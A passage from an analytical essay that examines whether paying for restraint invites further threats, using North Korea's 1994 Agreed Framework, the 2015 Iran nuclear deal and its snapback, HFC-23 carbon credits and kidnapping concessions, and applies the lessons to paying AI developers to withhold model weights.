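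On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. It later told American visitors that it had reprocessed all 8,000 fuel rods by the end of June. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003 and cancelled them in 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

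Christopher Lawrence's *Normalization by Other Means* (2020) describes two usual explanations for the framework's collapse. In one, the enrichment programme proves that North Korea always planned to cheat. In the other, both sides cheated, because the United States was so late in delivering what it had promised. If North Korea began enriching uranium before the deliveries fell behind, the delays can't have been its reason. In 2003 it denied having an enrichment programme, so it gave no account of when or why it had started one.

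North Korea could restart so quickly because it had kept its reactor, its reprocessing plant and the fuel rods. The Hoover essay had warned about this five years earlier, comparing the deal to "paying blackmail for a photograph but not getting the negative."

### How much plutonium did the freeze prevent?

The freeze lasted about eight years. According to the Hoover essay, the small reactor could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, the medium one enough for ten, and the large one enough for more than forty. The medium and large reactors were reportedly a year or two from completion, though that timeline may have been unrealistic, according to the essay. The rough estimates below show how much the amount of plutonium prevented by the freeze depends on when those two reactors would have opened.

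| Reactors running without the deal | Bombs' worth of plutonium by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| Small reactor only | 8 |
| Small reactor, and medium reactor from late 2000 | 28 |
| Small reactor, and medium reactor from late 1996 | 68 |
| All three, with the larger two from late 1996 | More than 300 |

The last row is hard to believe for a country whose economy was collapsing. In December 2005, three years after the freeze ended, North Korea was still only announcing that it would "pursue" larger reactors. Either the reactors had been much further from completion than outsiders feared, or the long interruption had set them back badly. Cirincione and Wolfsthal's figure of 10 to 12 bombs a year would give 80 to 96 over eight years only if the larger reactors had been ready from the start, so a few dozen seems a reasonable guess.

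The freeze only delayed North Korea's use of the 8,000 fuel rods, which the CIA thought held enough plutonium for several weapons. It also did nothing about any plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994, possibly enough for one or two bombs.

Even so, the United States got a lot for its own money. It spent $134 million over the first four years, when the small reactor alone could have made enough plutonium for four bombs. That is about $34 million per bomb's worth of plutonium, though the figure would be much higher with South Korean and Japanese spending included.

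*The Second Anniversary of the U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Accord* (Plunk, Allen and colleagues, 1996) records a Heritage Foundation panel at which the State Department's Charles Kartman asked critics of the deal what they would have done instead. Plunk replied that Washington should have held firm on inspections. The administration had feared that this would lead to war. If it was right, the deal also prevented a war that would have been far worse than North Korea having a few dozen bombs' worth of plutonium. But the United States might have got the inspections in return for much smaller concessions if North Korea was bluffing.

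### Why did North Korea want nuclear reactors?

Coal or oil power stations would have been cheaper and quicker to build than nuclear reactors, and would have suited North Korea's weak electricity grid better. The Hoover essay suggests that North Korea chose reactors because they were slow to build. It would have had to dismantle its own facilities soon after delivery, so a ten-year project let it keep them as a threat for longer.

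Lawrence explains the same choice differently. North Korea couldn't fuel or run light-water reactors without continual help from abroad, so accepting them would tie it to the outside world for decades. Building them would also commit the United States to a lasting relationship in a way that a written promise could not. Gallucci told Lawrence that the idea was to "hardwire us all in." On this view, the deal suffered because American politicians mistook the reactors for a bribe and became unwilling to pay for them.

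Some evidence supports Lawrence. State Department analysts noticed a debate inside North Korea between conservatives, who warned that the reactors would make the country dependent on others, and officials who wanted them as an opening to the West. A government interested only in stalling would have had less reason to worry about dependence. But the secret enrichment programme suggests that North Korea also wanted to keep a way to build weapons. Its officials may have wanted different things, and a slow reactor project suited both groups.

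Martin returned to the case in *Rewarding North Korea* (2002), which compares it with theories of economic sanctions that predict enemies will rarely offer each other rewards. Martin attributes the Agreed Framework, an apparent exception, partly to unusual circumstances. The Korean peninsula was exceptionally dangerous, Washington and its allies had no good alternative, and the cost to the United States was fairly low. The deal's later troubles fit the theories well. Domestic politics pushed both sides to demand a complete change in the relationship instead of the limited improvement they had agreed on.

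### Selling the freeze again

In June 2004 North Korea proposed another freeze and said its length would depend on "whether reward is made or not." It was offering temporary restraint in return for a reward, much like the forest leases in Harstad's model. In September 2005 North Korea pledged to abandon its nuclear weapons in a joint statement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. Talks on carrying out the pledge then stalled over about $25 million of North Korean money frozen in a Macau bank as a result of American action.

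A new deal followed in February 2007, four months after the nuclear test. North Korea would get 50,000 tons of fuel oil for shutting down its facilities at Yongbyon, the site it had frozen in 1994, and another 950,000 tons or the equivalent for disabling its nuclear facilities and declaring all its programmes. It began shutting down the site only after it got the $25 million back, and the IAEA confirmed the shutdown in July. The talks broke down in 2009 after another rocket launch and disagreements over verification.

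North Korea had therefore agreed twice to halt work at the same site in exchange for aid. The second deal offered it less. A million tons of oil was only two years' supply under the 1994 agreement, and the new deal included only a promise to discuss reactors. The payers also got less, because North Korea now had nuclear weapons and was not giving them up immediately. The two deals don't show that each payment raised the price of the next.

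Volpe counts the 1994 agreement as a bargaining success, but it did not keep North Korea from getting the bomb. Kim Jong Un declared the country's nuclear arsenal "complete" in January 2018, later summits with President Trump did not lead to disarmament, and North Korea remains nuclear-armed in 2026. *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* (Wertz 2018, updated April 2026) describes the country's pursuit of nuclear weapons as Washington's main concern on the peninsula for the past three decades.

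### What carries over to AI weights

A developer paid to withhold a model would keep the weights, just as North Korea kept its fuel rods. North Korea also worked on uranium after freezing its plutonium programme, and a developer could similarly get around a contract that named only a particular file by training a similar model and publishing that.

The form of payment matters too. The new reactors would have been large enough to produce more plutonium than the old ones, though in a form harder for North Korea to use. Paying a developer in chips carries a similar risk. Giving it access to a stronger closed model would make it dependent on that model, which is closer to how Lawrence sees the reactors' effect on North Korea.

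North Korea had to cut inspectors' seals in front of cameras, and by its own account it then needed about six months to reprocess its fuel, which gave other governments time to respond. Inspectors would be much less useful for AI model weights, because a release would give no such warning.

On the other hand, a failed deal over weights could leave less danger than the Agreed Framework did, because models go out of date, whereas the fuel rods were as useful for making bombs in 2003 as in 1994.

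North Korea's bargaining position was also unusually strong. An attack on its reactors risked a war that could have devastated Seoul, and the Americans doubted that China would support sanctions. A government has much better alternatives to paying when it is dealing with a company subject to its laws. A nuclear-armed state with a dangerous AI model would be a harder case, especially if sanctions would do little harm to its economy.

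## Was sanctions relief in the Iran nuclear deal a payment, and did it invite more threats?

The deal Iran reached with six powers in July 2015 mostly restored what sanctions had taken away, including oil customers, access to foreign banks and tens of billions of dollars of Iran's own money. The 1994 agreement, by contrast, promised North Korea oil and reactors it had never owned. Even so, opponents in Washington called the Iran deal a payoff. In 2018 the United States left the deal while Iran was still keeping to its main limits. A year later Iran began to break those limits in steps, which it said it would reverse if it could sell its oil again.

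### What Iran gave up

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Because the same centrifuges can make both, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) limited centrifuges as well as uranium. Iran negotiated the agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

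| Subject | What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, its main plant | No more than 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | Under 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | Continuous surveillance | 20 years |
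| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | Checks at every plant that makes it | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed. American officials estimated that it could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and that the deal's limits increased that time to about a year.

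Iran had to act before sanctions were lifted. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that it had done so, and the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions the same day. Martin thought the Agreed Framework suffered from leaving the largest rewards until last, and the Iran deal avoided that problem. But the United States stopped applying its sanctions laws without repealing most of them, so a later president could apply them again.

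### How much money did Iran get?

Iran kept selling oil under sanctions but could not bring the proceeds home. The money piled up in banks in countries such as China, India, Japan and South Korea, according to WNYC's *Lifting Sanctions Will Release $100 Billion To Iran. Then What?* (2015). Estimates of the total differed.

| Who gave the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Some American conservatives | Up to $150 billion |
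| Jack Lew, US Treasury Secretary | $115 billion in theory, $56 billion in practice |
| Iran's central bank | $29 billion readily available, $45 billion tied up |
| Nader Habibi, an economist at Brandeis University | $25 billion to $50 billion |

The Washington Times (2016) reported Lew's figures, and PolitiFact collected the others. Most of the disagreement is over what to count. Lew said more than $20 billion was committed to projects with China and tens of billions more were in loans that borrowers were not repaying. President Obama first spoke of about $100 billion and later of $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Fortune (2015). Fortune also noted that in Iran the larger figures came mostly from the government's conservative critics. In both countries, people who disliked the government that made the deal tended to think it involved more money.

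The Washington Institute pointed out that Iran could already spend much of the restricted money on goods in the countries that held it. For those funds, the deal only let Iran buy from other countries. A reasonable estimate is that the deal freed about $50 billion for Iran to spend, not counting its income from selling more oil afterwards.

### When is lifting a penalty a payment?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *2015 Iran Nuclear Deal* (2016) objects to calling this money a US payment, since it belonged to Iran all along. But a payment for restraint doesn't have to be new money. The deal left Iran much better off than it had been the day before, though Iran recovered only part of what it had lost by enriching uranium.

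Governments thinking of copying Iran would care about the second comparison. Suppose an unsanctioned state starts enriching uranium in the hope of a similar deal, and other countries freeze $50 billion of its oil money and return it three years later. The state has lost three years' use of the money, worth roughly $15 billion at 10% interest, and has paid for the centrifuges. It has also sold less oil. The US Treasury estimated in 2015 that sanctions had cost Iran more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012. Sanctions relief therefore offers nothing to a state that isn't already under sanctions. A fund that pays cash for restraint is different because it attracts anyone who can make a convincing threat.

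One gap in this protection against copycats is that a state may expect its punishment to be short. Suppose sanctions would cost it $20 billion a year. At 10% interest, permanent sanctions would be equivalent to losing $200 billion today, but sanctions that a deal ended after three years would be equivalent to losing only about $50 billion. A state that valued the technology it could keep after a deal at $100 billion would go ahead only if it expected such a deal. Even though relief isn't a payment to such a state, expecting it lowers the cost of misbehaving.

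Some states are already under sanctions for other reasons, so they could start a dangerous programme to have something to trade without first suffering a new penalty. The 2015 deal limited this risk by lifting only nuclear-related sanctions and leaving American sanctions over terrorism and human rights in place. A Chinese AI company that can't buy the best American chips is in a similar position to a state already under sanctions.

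Finally, the deal let Iran continue enriching uranium on a smaller scale, although the Security Council had demanded since 2006 that it stop altogether. The United Arab Emirates had promised the United States in 2009 that it would not enrich at all. In October 2015 Ed Royce, a Republican congressman who opposed the deal, reported that the Emirati ambassador had told him the country no longer felt bound by that promise. The Emirates did not go on to build an enrichment plant, but the complaint shows that a state that had never been in trouble over its nuclear program might envy Iran's permission to enrich.

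The negotiators seem to have foreseen that other states might seek similar deals. The preamble to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* states that its measures should not be considered "as setting precedents for any other state." Such a clause may help a payer's lawyers refuse the next request, but it can't stop other governments from noticing what Iran got.

### Was the $400 million in cash a ransom?

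On 17 January 2016, the day after the sanctions ended, Iran released American prisoners and received $400 million in euros, Swiss francs and other foreign banknotes. The Obama administration announced a financial settlement with Iran that day but did not mention the cash. When The Wall Street Journal reported the delivery in August, Republicans called it a ransom.

The administration replied that it had settled an old debt. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had paid the United States $400 million for military equipment that the Americans never delivered. Iran had sought the money at a tribunal in The Hague since the early 1980s. The two governments settled for the original sum plus $1.3 billion in interest, and the administration argued that the tribunal might have awarded Iran much more. The United States paid in cash because sanctions had cut Iran off from normal banking.

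Later in August, the State Department acknowledged that it had held back the $400 million until the prisoners left, to keep its leverage over Iran. The cash therefore depended on their release, but whether it was a ransom depends on what the United States would have done without the prisoners, which outsiders can only guess. If the tribunal would have ordered the payment anyway, Iran received no more than it was owed, and the United States used a debt to get its citizens out. If the United States settled that weekend only because Iran held prisoners, then holding them at least got Iran its money sooner.

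Whatever the lawyers concluded, observers saw prisoners leave and cash arrive on the same day. Mohammad Reza Naqdi, an Iranian militia commander, told state media that the money was the price of releasing American spies. Iran arrested more Americans later in 2016, and critics took this as proof that the payment had encouraged the arrests. But Iran had been arresting Americans for years before any cash arrived, so the payment can't have started the practice.

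In September 2023 Iran freed five more Americans after Washington let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could use it for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. The next month, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed not to let Iran draw on the money, although Iran had already sent the prisoners home.

### The American exit and Iran's deadlines

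In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and reimpose its sanctions. He objected that the limits on Iran would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups abroad. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

The other members stayed in the deal, but American sanctions also penalized foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to a few hundred thousand by mid-2019.

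Iran kept to the limits for another year. On 8 May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing the caps on its stockpiles. He said it would also enrich uranium to a higher level unless the remaining members restored its oil sales and banking links within 60 days. They did not, and Iran took a further step roughly every 60 days until January 2020.

| Date | Iran's step |
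|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the 300 kg stockpile limit, then enriches to about 4.5% |
| September 2019 | Drops the limits on centrifuge research |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Announces that it no longer accepts any limit on its number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ends the extra inspections it had accepted under the deal |
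| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% |

By late 2025 Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium had reached nearly 50 times the agreed limit, according to an IAEA report summarised in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). That is about ten tonnes of uranium, most of it enriched to low levels. But in June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

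### Leverage or retaliation?

Iran's behaviour in 2019 looks much like extortion. It set deadlines, chose steps it could undo and eventually named a price. In September, while France was trying to arrange a $15 billion credit line, Abbas Araghchi, then a deputy foreign minister, said Iran would return to full compliance only if it received that sum over four months. One could conclude that Iran had learned from the 2015 deal that it could use its centrifuges to get money.

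But Iran was already seeking concessions in return for nuclear cooperation twelve years before the 2015 deal. A former spokesman for its nuclear negotiators, quoted by Volpe, said that in 2003, after outsiders exposed its secret nuclear work, Iran set out to "obtain maximum concessions" from foreign governments. The 2015 deal may have confirmed that this could work, but the strategy is not reliable. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, finds that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build a bomb, while many others failed.

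The timing fits retaliation better than extortion. While the relief lasted, Iran complained that foreign banks were still avoiding it, but it stayed within the deal's main limits. North Korea kept finding new things to charge for while it was receiving oil. Iran had also stated in the 2015 text that it would treat renewed sanctions as "grounds to cease performing its commitments" in whole or in part. Some of its later steps followed attacks. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% after gunmen killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and enrichment to 60% began days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021.

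Iran proposed to resume the nuclear limits for $15 billion. Under Nozick's test, whether this was an offer or a threat depends largely on whether Iran was still obliged to keep to those limits. It was an offer if the American exit had released Iran from the deal, but a threat against Britain, France and Germany, which had tried to keep trade going, if Iran still had that obligation to them.

But retaliation doesn't explain why Iran enriched uranium to 60%. Before the deal it had enriched to just under 20%, so it could have cancelled all its concessions without going higher, and none of its power stations needs uranium enriched to 60%. The most likely explanation is that the American exit set off the breaches and Iran then saw how much pressure they created. Governments still disagree about which mattered more. When the Security Council debated Iran in September 2025, China's representative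 said that American policy had left it "no choice" but to scale back compliance, and France's said that Iran had chosen to do so. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records both speeches.

The Iran deal is weak evidence that paying for restraint produces threats, because the threats of 2019 came after the payer had taken the reward away. Those threats do show that a holder that has kept its equipment can respond to a payer's default with a new demand.

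### How snapback works

The negotiators expected that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China might then veto new UN sanctions, so they designed a procedure in which a veto would bring sanctions back.

1. A member that thinks another is breaking the deal complains to a commission of all the members, which has 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. The members' foreign ministers, a three-person advisory board or both then have another 15 days. If the board gives an opinion, the commission has up to five days to consider it.
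3. A member that is still dissatisfied can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance."
4. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
5. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Sievers and Daws (2020) report in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* that some diplomats called snapback "reversing the power of the veto." Normally all five permanent members have to vote for sanctions or abstain. Under snapback, any one of them can restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted. Sanctions also return if the resolution gets fewer than the nine votes it needs, so the votes of the Council's elected members can also affect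 the outcome.

The snapback process takes at least 65 days from the first complaint, according to *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015). The returning sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed before snapback. The procedure was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal came into force.

This gave the countries lifting sanctions strong protection and Iran very little. The complaining member had to believe that Iran was breaking the deal but didn't have to prove it. Iran had no similar way to make the United States resume sanctions relief and could only stop keeping its own promises.

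### Snapback in use

The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that it had left only a "non-binding political arrangement" and still had the right to start snapback under the Security Council's resolution. The deal's remaining members disagreed. The UN Secretary-General said the uncertainty prevented him from acting, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). By leaving the deal, the United States had therefore given up its best tool for punishing Iran's later breaches.

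Britain, France and Germany had started the complaints process in January 2020 but then agreed to extend its deadlines indefinitely. The process was still on hold in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and Iran stopped letting inspectors into the damaged ones. With the October expiry date approaching, the three governments offered to delay snapback if Iran cooperated with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its stockpile and returned to serious talks. They judged that Iran had not met these conditions and notified the Security Council on 28 August.

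On 19 September four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against, and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

The three governments probably acted when they did because their power to restore sanctions would have expired within weeks. Without an expiry date, they could have kept the threat in reserve. Once they used the power, they could no longer bargain by offering to hold back.

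It is unclear how much the returning sanctions hurt Iran. The most damaging American ones had been back since 2018, so Iran had already lost most of its reward. China, Russia and Iran called the European move legally void, arguing that the Security Council's resolution had expired on 18 October and UN sanctions with it. Major trading partners can still ignore a legal obligation that snapback restores automatically. Iranian officials responded to the European move by suggesting the country might leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although they said it still wouldn't build a bomb.

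### War and another deal

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said a key reason for the war was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil.

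In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the fighting. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States would immediately let it sell oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The American sanctions would again be easy to restore, because a draft that officials read to reporters waived them without permanently ending them (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The two sides gave themselves 60 days to agree on the rest. They also planned to discuss a $300 billion reconstruction fund for Iran, according to Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026).

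Such a fund would have been a payment in the ordinary sense, because Iran would have received new money from other countries. It would have been more than five times what Lew thought Iran could freely use in 2016. That doesn't show that the price of Iranian restraint had risen fivefold, because the fund was only a proposal, it would have covered war damage, and Iran was also offering to reopen the strait in exchange.

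The 60 days passed without a final agreement. In early November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed diplomacy after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relayed an Al Arabiya report that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed limiting Iran's enrichment to 3.67%, the same level as in 2015. But on 12 November, Trump wrote that the United States didn't need a deal because "we've got their money" and control of the strait.

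The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that the next day the IAEA described regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is believed to keep its uranium enriched to 60%, and asked to inspect the material. By early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports and the two sides were still exchanging strikes. Araghchi, now foreign minister, said the Americans had betrayed every negotiation "either by starting a war or by violating agreements they themselves made." ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) also quotes him saying "There is no trust", though he did not rule out more talks.

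Few governments would now see Iran's path as an easy way to make money. Some might decide that bargaining over an unfinished bomb is more dangerous than completing one, since North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed it. A holder of dangerous AI weights could reason similarly and publish them before anyone could intervene.

### Payers that can't bind their successors

Iran had warning that the American promise might not last. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to its leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen." The deal's text committed the United States only to "best efforts in good faith" to sustain it. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden's negotiators could not give.

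*Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't* (Pauly, 2019) argues that threats often fail because the target doesn't believe that obeying will spare it from punishment. Governments can make a promise to spare the target more believable by keeping separate demands separate and controlling their own coalition. In 2018 the United States did neither. Two weeks after leaving the deal, it issued twelve demands, which covered missiles and armed groups as well as uranium. It had also reimposed sanctions over the objections of its European partners. Iran learned that it could meet the nuclear demand and still be punished.

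The risk that a later government will cancel payments makes restraint more expensive to buy. In the running example, a developer would gain $200 million by publishing a model's weights. Suppose the government promises three payments of $100 million, and an election after the first brings a 50% chance that the new government cancels the other two. The developer would receive $200 million on average, just enough to make up for not publishing. So the government has to promise $300 million to offset a $200 million gain. It could pay the $200 million upfront, but then it would have nothing left to withhold if the developer published.

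A coalition can't necessarily keep its promises if one member withdraws. After the United States left the Iran deal, the other five powers stayed in but could not deliver most of the benefits, because their companies feared American sanctions. If a coalition paid a developer in advanced chips, and one country controlled the supply, that country's next election could end the payments even if every other member wanted to continue them.

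### Breaches that nobody can reverse

Both sides could reverse course under the Iran deal. Iran could dilute uranium and put centrifuges back into storage, although its engineers would keep what they had learned from running more advanced machines. The other countries could restore sanctions and lift them again. Iran's first breaches, such as enriching uranium to 4.5% when the limit was 3.67%, were small enough to signal anger without ending the deal. This gave diplomats several years to negotiate, but they failed.

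Publishing an AI model's weights leaves no such room, even if the developer starts with a weaker model. The 65-day snapback process would be far too slow when an upload takes hours.

Breaches by the payer are also more dangerous with model weights. When the United States stopped keeping its promises, Iran could respond in proportion, but a developer whose payments stop has few options between publishing the weights and continuing to wait. If the government skipped a single $100 million payment while the model was still far ahead of its rivals, it could suffer the full $2 billion harm.

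## Is there measured evidence that paying for restraint produces more threats?

It is hard to learn from North Korea and Iran because nobody can see what either would have done without the offer of a deal. Researchers can learn more from cases where many recipients were paid and someone recorded their behavior before and after. Such records exist for kidnappers and for factories that earned money by destroying waste gas. Newer figures cover ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them.

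### Factories that earned money from waste

Chemical plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme, plants in developing countries could earn credits for destroying this gas and sell them to polluters in richer countries. Each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits.

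*China's greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that a plant spent about €0.17 to earn a credit that sold for €12 on average. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) puts the cost at under €1 and the peak price, reached in 2008, at more than €24.

Suppose a plant makes 20,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces waste gas equal to 3% of that, or 600 tonnes. At the average credit price, it earns about €84 million a year from credits and spends about €1.2 million on destroying the gas. China taxed this revenue at 65%, but a Chinese plant would still keep about 25 times what it spent on destroying the gas. If the plant cut its waste rate to 2%, it would lose €28 million a year in credits before tax.

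Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from registered projects to check whether plants responded to this incentive. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. The scheme's rules also seemed to determine how much refrigerant they made. One plant sharply cut or stopped production once it had earned all the credits it could for the period.

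This is good evidence that plants responded to the credits, but it does not show how much extra gas they made overall. A plant that slowed down after reaching its limit may only have shifted production earlier, into the months when it could earn credits. Measuring the extra gas would require knowing how much the plant would have produced without the scheme.

### Safeguards that partly failed

The regulators had expected some of this. They capped each plant's credits at its highest refrigerant output in the years up to 2004, multiplied by either its lowest waste rate in those years or 3%, whichever was lower. They also excluded plants that had not operated for at least three years of that period, so nobody could build a new plant to earn credits.

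The regulators announced the programme in 2003 but counted output through 2004, so owners had a year or more to raise their limits by producing more. An earlier study by Michael Wara found signs that they did. Economists had predicted this kind of baseline inflation for pollution subsidies. The rules also treated a plant's past waste rate as normal, even if the plant could have run more cleanly.

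Russian plants, which earned credits under a separate Kyoto Protocol scheme, responded more strongly. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied two that destroyed HFC-23 and sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), another powerful greenhouse gas. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that at one of them, waste SF6 rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% after crediting began. Production of useful chemicals did not rise to match, so ordinary growth can't explain the increase.

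Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 million to 33 million extra credits. These would have been worth at least €560 million at the 2008 price of more than €20 each, but the price later fell below €1, so the plants may have earned much less. Only 3% of the credits in the Russian plants' scheme came from projects with international oversight.

Two plants are a tiny sample, but they can be usefully compared with 12 CDM plants, whose average waste rate was 3.2% in 2002, before owners knew about the scheme, and 2.83% in 2012. The CDM capped the waste rate that could earn credits at 3%, so plants had little reason to raise their rates, although some had good reason not to lower them.

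### Did the errors cancel out?

In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) defended the CDM against its critics, pointing out that the scheme made errors in both directions. Some credits rewarded cuts that never happened, and each one let a buyer emit more. But the limits stayed fixed while refrigerant production grew, so plants also destroyed some gas without earning anything for it.

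The study covered the 12 plants, 11 in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013. Nobody knew what the plants would have emitted without the scheme, so Munnings and colleagues tried three assumptions. The table gives the results in tonnes of HFC-23 for the version they consider closest to the real scheme.

| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credited cuts that did not happen | Real cuts that earned no credit | Net effect on emissions |
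|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | 7,977 more |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | 15 less |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | 34,000 less |

The main finding, that the errors nearly cancelled out, comes from the middle row, which relies on one industry expert's suggestion that a typical plant's emissions would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2008 and then stopped growing. With slightly different growth, the errors would not cancel so closely. The low assumption looks doubtful, however, because under it plants would have started installing destruction equipment unprompted from 2005, and Munnings and colleagues knew of no plant in a developing country that had done so outside the scheme. The CDM therefore probably did not increase emissions overall.

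Plants may still have exploited the scheme. Munnings and colleagues also calculated what plants' limits would have been if output had grown from its 2002 level at a forecast rate. The actual limits produced 9% to 14% more credits than these would have, and the extra credits were worth roughly €490 million to €720 million at €12 each. Some of the difference may be honest growth, since Chinese refrigerant production rose faster than forecast. The rest is probably the best available measure of moral hazard in a payment for restraint. It is much smaller than the eightfold rise in the Russian plant's waste rate.

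The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, gave a far higher figure. It wrote that a UN panel had recognised at least two thirds of the credits as fraudulent, whereas the middle row of the table implies that about 14% were unearned. The two figures seem to use different baselines. Munnings and colleagues compared the credits with what plants would probably have emitted, while the two-thirds figure matches a comparison with a plant running at a 1% waste rate.

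### A stricter benchmark, and a threat

Schneider proposed replacing each plant's own record with an ambitious benchmark, so that plants would earn credits for only part of the gas they destroyed. In November 2011 the CDM's board cut the allowed credits by two thirds, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011). The new rules assumed a waste rate of 1%, lower than the 1.37% achieved by the cleanest large plant on record, so running a plant badly would no longer earn anything extra. At the old price, the plant in the example would still receive about €28 million a year for work costing €1.2 million, so it would still have a reason to make more refrigerant if its limit allowed.

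In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argued that no benchmark could solve the problem because the board could not credibly refuse to pay. Suppose an owner starts a polluting project only to earn credits. Once it is running, the board can either issue credits and have most of the gas destroyed, or refuse and see all of it released. Issuing credits is then better for the climate, and the owner knows this in advance. Refusing to pay a few owners in order to build a tough reputation would not help if later owners went ahead anyway.

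Calel doubted that the board could commit itself to issuing fewer credits, but four months later the board did so. The European Union had already decided in June 2011 to ban its companies from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013. Real payers could therefore tighten their terms, though only after several years and hundreds of millions of credits. Some of them had an interest in the old terms. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2010) complained that the World Bank had defended the projects without disclosing that it had helped buy almost 129 million of their credits for €775 million.

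The prospect of losing the money did produce a threat. Carbon Market Watch's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) accused China of demanding a "climate ransom" after the board decided to revise its rules. A year later Xie Fei, an official at a Chinese government fund that collected revenue from the credits, said that without trading, the plants would "stop incinerating the gases". Both accounts come from campaigners who wanted the credits abolished.

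It is unclear whether Xie's statement amounted to a "ransom" demand. The plants had released the gas before the scheme existed, so by that baseline Xie was only describing a return to normal. But continuing to destroy the gas would have cost them very little, and the Chinese government had already collected $1.3 billion in tax on the credits. A developer paid for several years to withhold its models could similarly describe publishing them as a return to its old business, even if it no longer had any other reason to publish.

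### Concessions and later kidnappings

The waste-gas studies measure how existing plants behaved, because the rules excluded new ones. Kidnapping offers better evidence on whether payments attract imitators, because nobody can exclude new kidnappers.

The United States has refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, partly to deter them. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found evidence that this policy helps deter them. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they don't pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries that have a reputation for making deals, including France, Germany and Italy. They modeled kidnappings as random events with an average monthly rate and looked for dates when that rate changed.

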